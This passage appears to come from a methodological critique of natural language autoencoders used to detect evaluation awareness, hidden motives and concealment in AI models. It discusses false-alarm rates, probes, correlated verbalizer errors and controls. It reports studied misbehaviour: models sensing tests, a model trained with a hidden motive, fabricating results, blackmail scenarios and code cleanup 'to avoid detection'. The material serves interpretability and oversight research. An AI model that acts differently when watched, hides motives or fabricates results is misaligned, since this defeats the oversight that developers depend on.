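| The model knew that even numbers earned a reward | Change "reward" to "penalty" and steer in the same way | The model gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector |

The training data provides the strongest of these checks because it does not depend on the NLA. The two steering checks use the reconstructor and show that the edited content affects the output. Šekrst and Geld point out that the last result is consistent with a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a particular answer.

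### Evaluation awareness in the Mythos Preview card

The Mythos Preview card reports evaluation awareness in 7.6% of turns in behavioural audits and about 0.3% in internal coding sessions. These rates depend heavily on a verbalizer. Anthropic removed audit conversations that openly mentioned evaluation and applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant" at the start of each turn. A language model then graded the verbalizer's descriptions.

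In most of the 7.6%, the model's own text did not mention a test. Another 9.4% of audit turns showed ambiguous signs.

The gap between audits and coding sessions is unlikely to be due to chance. But more audit cases were ambiguous than positive, and counting the ambiguous ones as positive would raise the audit figure to 17%. A reviewer would also need to know how many coding turns were ambiguous.

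It is also unclear what the gap measures. In one audit conversation, the model had the role of a shopping assistant on a darknet marketplace, and the verbalizer produced the description "constructed dialogue for training or evaluation purposes". This could reflect the model's belief about the dialogue, or it could be a fair description of a text that looks artificial.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to address this with Claude Opus 4.6. Readings of evaluation awareness were more common in tests than in real use. They rose when the researchers steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the readings stayed level or fell. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way.

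Results on real coding transcripts support their reply. The verbalizer gave awareness readings in 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, where the concept of evaluation was present but nothing indicated that the model was being tested.

The rates also depend on how many tokens the researchers describe. For Opus 4.6, they described 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness. If false alarms were independent, a 4% false-alarm rate per transcript would mean about 0.08% per description, and describing 500 tokens would falsely flag about 34% of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but that figure cannot be compared with the 7.6% of turns in Mythos Preview.

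Verbalizers can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbalizer detected this suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to those remarks did not mention it. When a verbalizer detects no awareness, this is therefore weak evidence that the model believed the scenario was real.

### Agreement with a separate probe

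For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe, a single direction computed from prompts that presented a situation as a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer. Either method could be inaccurate, or the two could be measuring different things.

Anthropic has more confidence in transcripts that both the verbalizer and the probe flagged, and presents four examples in which the probe's activation was in the top 5%. If the verbalizer flags 7.6% of turns and the probe independently flags 5%, both will flag 0.38% of turns by chance. Four examples can't show that the overlap is larger than that, so a reviewer should ask how many turns both methods flagged.

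### When repeated mentions are wrong together

Anthropic acknowledges in the card that verbalizers' descriptions contain made-up details. But if a concept appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens, Anthropic regards this as "solid evidence" that the activations represent it.

The rule has some support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. These claims were about the text, though, not the model's reasoning.

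Repeated mentions of a concept add less evidence when they share errors, as with repeated firings of one feature. Suppose a concept has an even chance of being present, and the verbalizer mentions it 60% of the time when it is present and 20% of the time when it is not. One mention raises the chance to 75%. Five independent mentions would raise it to 99.6%, because each one triples the odds. If all five share one cause, the chance stays at 75%.

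Several things could produce a shared error:

- Neighbouring activations contain much of the same context, so whatever misled the verbalizer at one token is probably still there at the next.
- The same verbalizer writes every description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the summaries used to start its training introduce unknown biases.
- The verbalizer has knowledge of its own. If it has learned that stories about shutting down an AI are often safety tests, it may write "safety evaluation" whenever it detects such a story.

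Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found this last problem in an earlier kind of verbalizer (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2025). They taught the verbalizer, but not the model under study, facts about invented people. When the verbalizer then read that model's activations, it gave the answers it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these were lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the facts could not have come from the activations.

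Mentions in separate transcripts are better evidence than mentions on neighbouring tokens. A second verbalizer helps too, provided it learned from different summaries.

### Checks to request

**Planted facts.** The developer can set up situations where it knows the answer and count how often the verbalizer gets it right. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. They checked whether descriptions of the invented passage indicated fabrication. The false-alarm rate on transcripts without fabrication was about 1%. The hit rate varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA, so a developer should test the verbalizer it used.

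Anthropic also had auditing agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. NLAs are therefore useful for finding leads, but most attempts still failed.

A matched control keeps the text the same and changes only the model. A verbalizer that only paraphrases the text should then write the same thing each time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test with three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers for the same text, so it was using the activations.

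Another control is to give a second reader only the transcript. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with NLA descriptions did no better than agents with only the transcript. The descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. A developer who cites a description to explain why a model acted has probably added the causal claim themselves.

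A search of the training data, a probe or a steering experiment can provide an independent check on a description. SAE features from the same layer are a weaker check when the description describes a motive, because the SAE and the method that produced the description read the same activations, and both could respond to the topic of the text rather than to a motive.

**Blind grading.** A grader has to decide whether a description such as "careful evaluation of multiple sources" indicates awareness of a test. The blinded procedure for withheld examples works here too, with descriptions from audits and ordinary work mixed together and the transcripts left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found 97% agreement between their automated grader and human grades on 186 descriptions, but this doesn't establish the false-alarm rate. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions and read 50 per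 transcript, it would flag at least one description in about 78% of transcripts with no real awareness. The 4% rate in coding transcripts suggests that the grader made far fewer false alarms there, but ambiguous descriptions may be more common in tests.

When a safety claim depends on one phrase, the developer can also test that phrase against its closest innocent alternative. For the self-deleting code, the developer could replace "cleanup to avoid detection" with "cleanup to keep file comparisons clean", the reason in the model's own comment, and see which version reconstructs the activation better. If the two score about the same, the scores don't support concealment over tidying up as the explanation.
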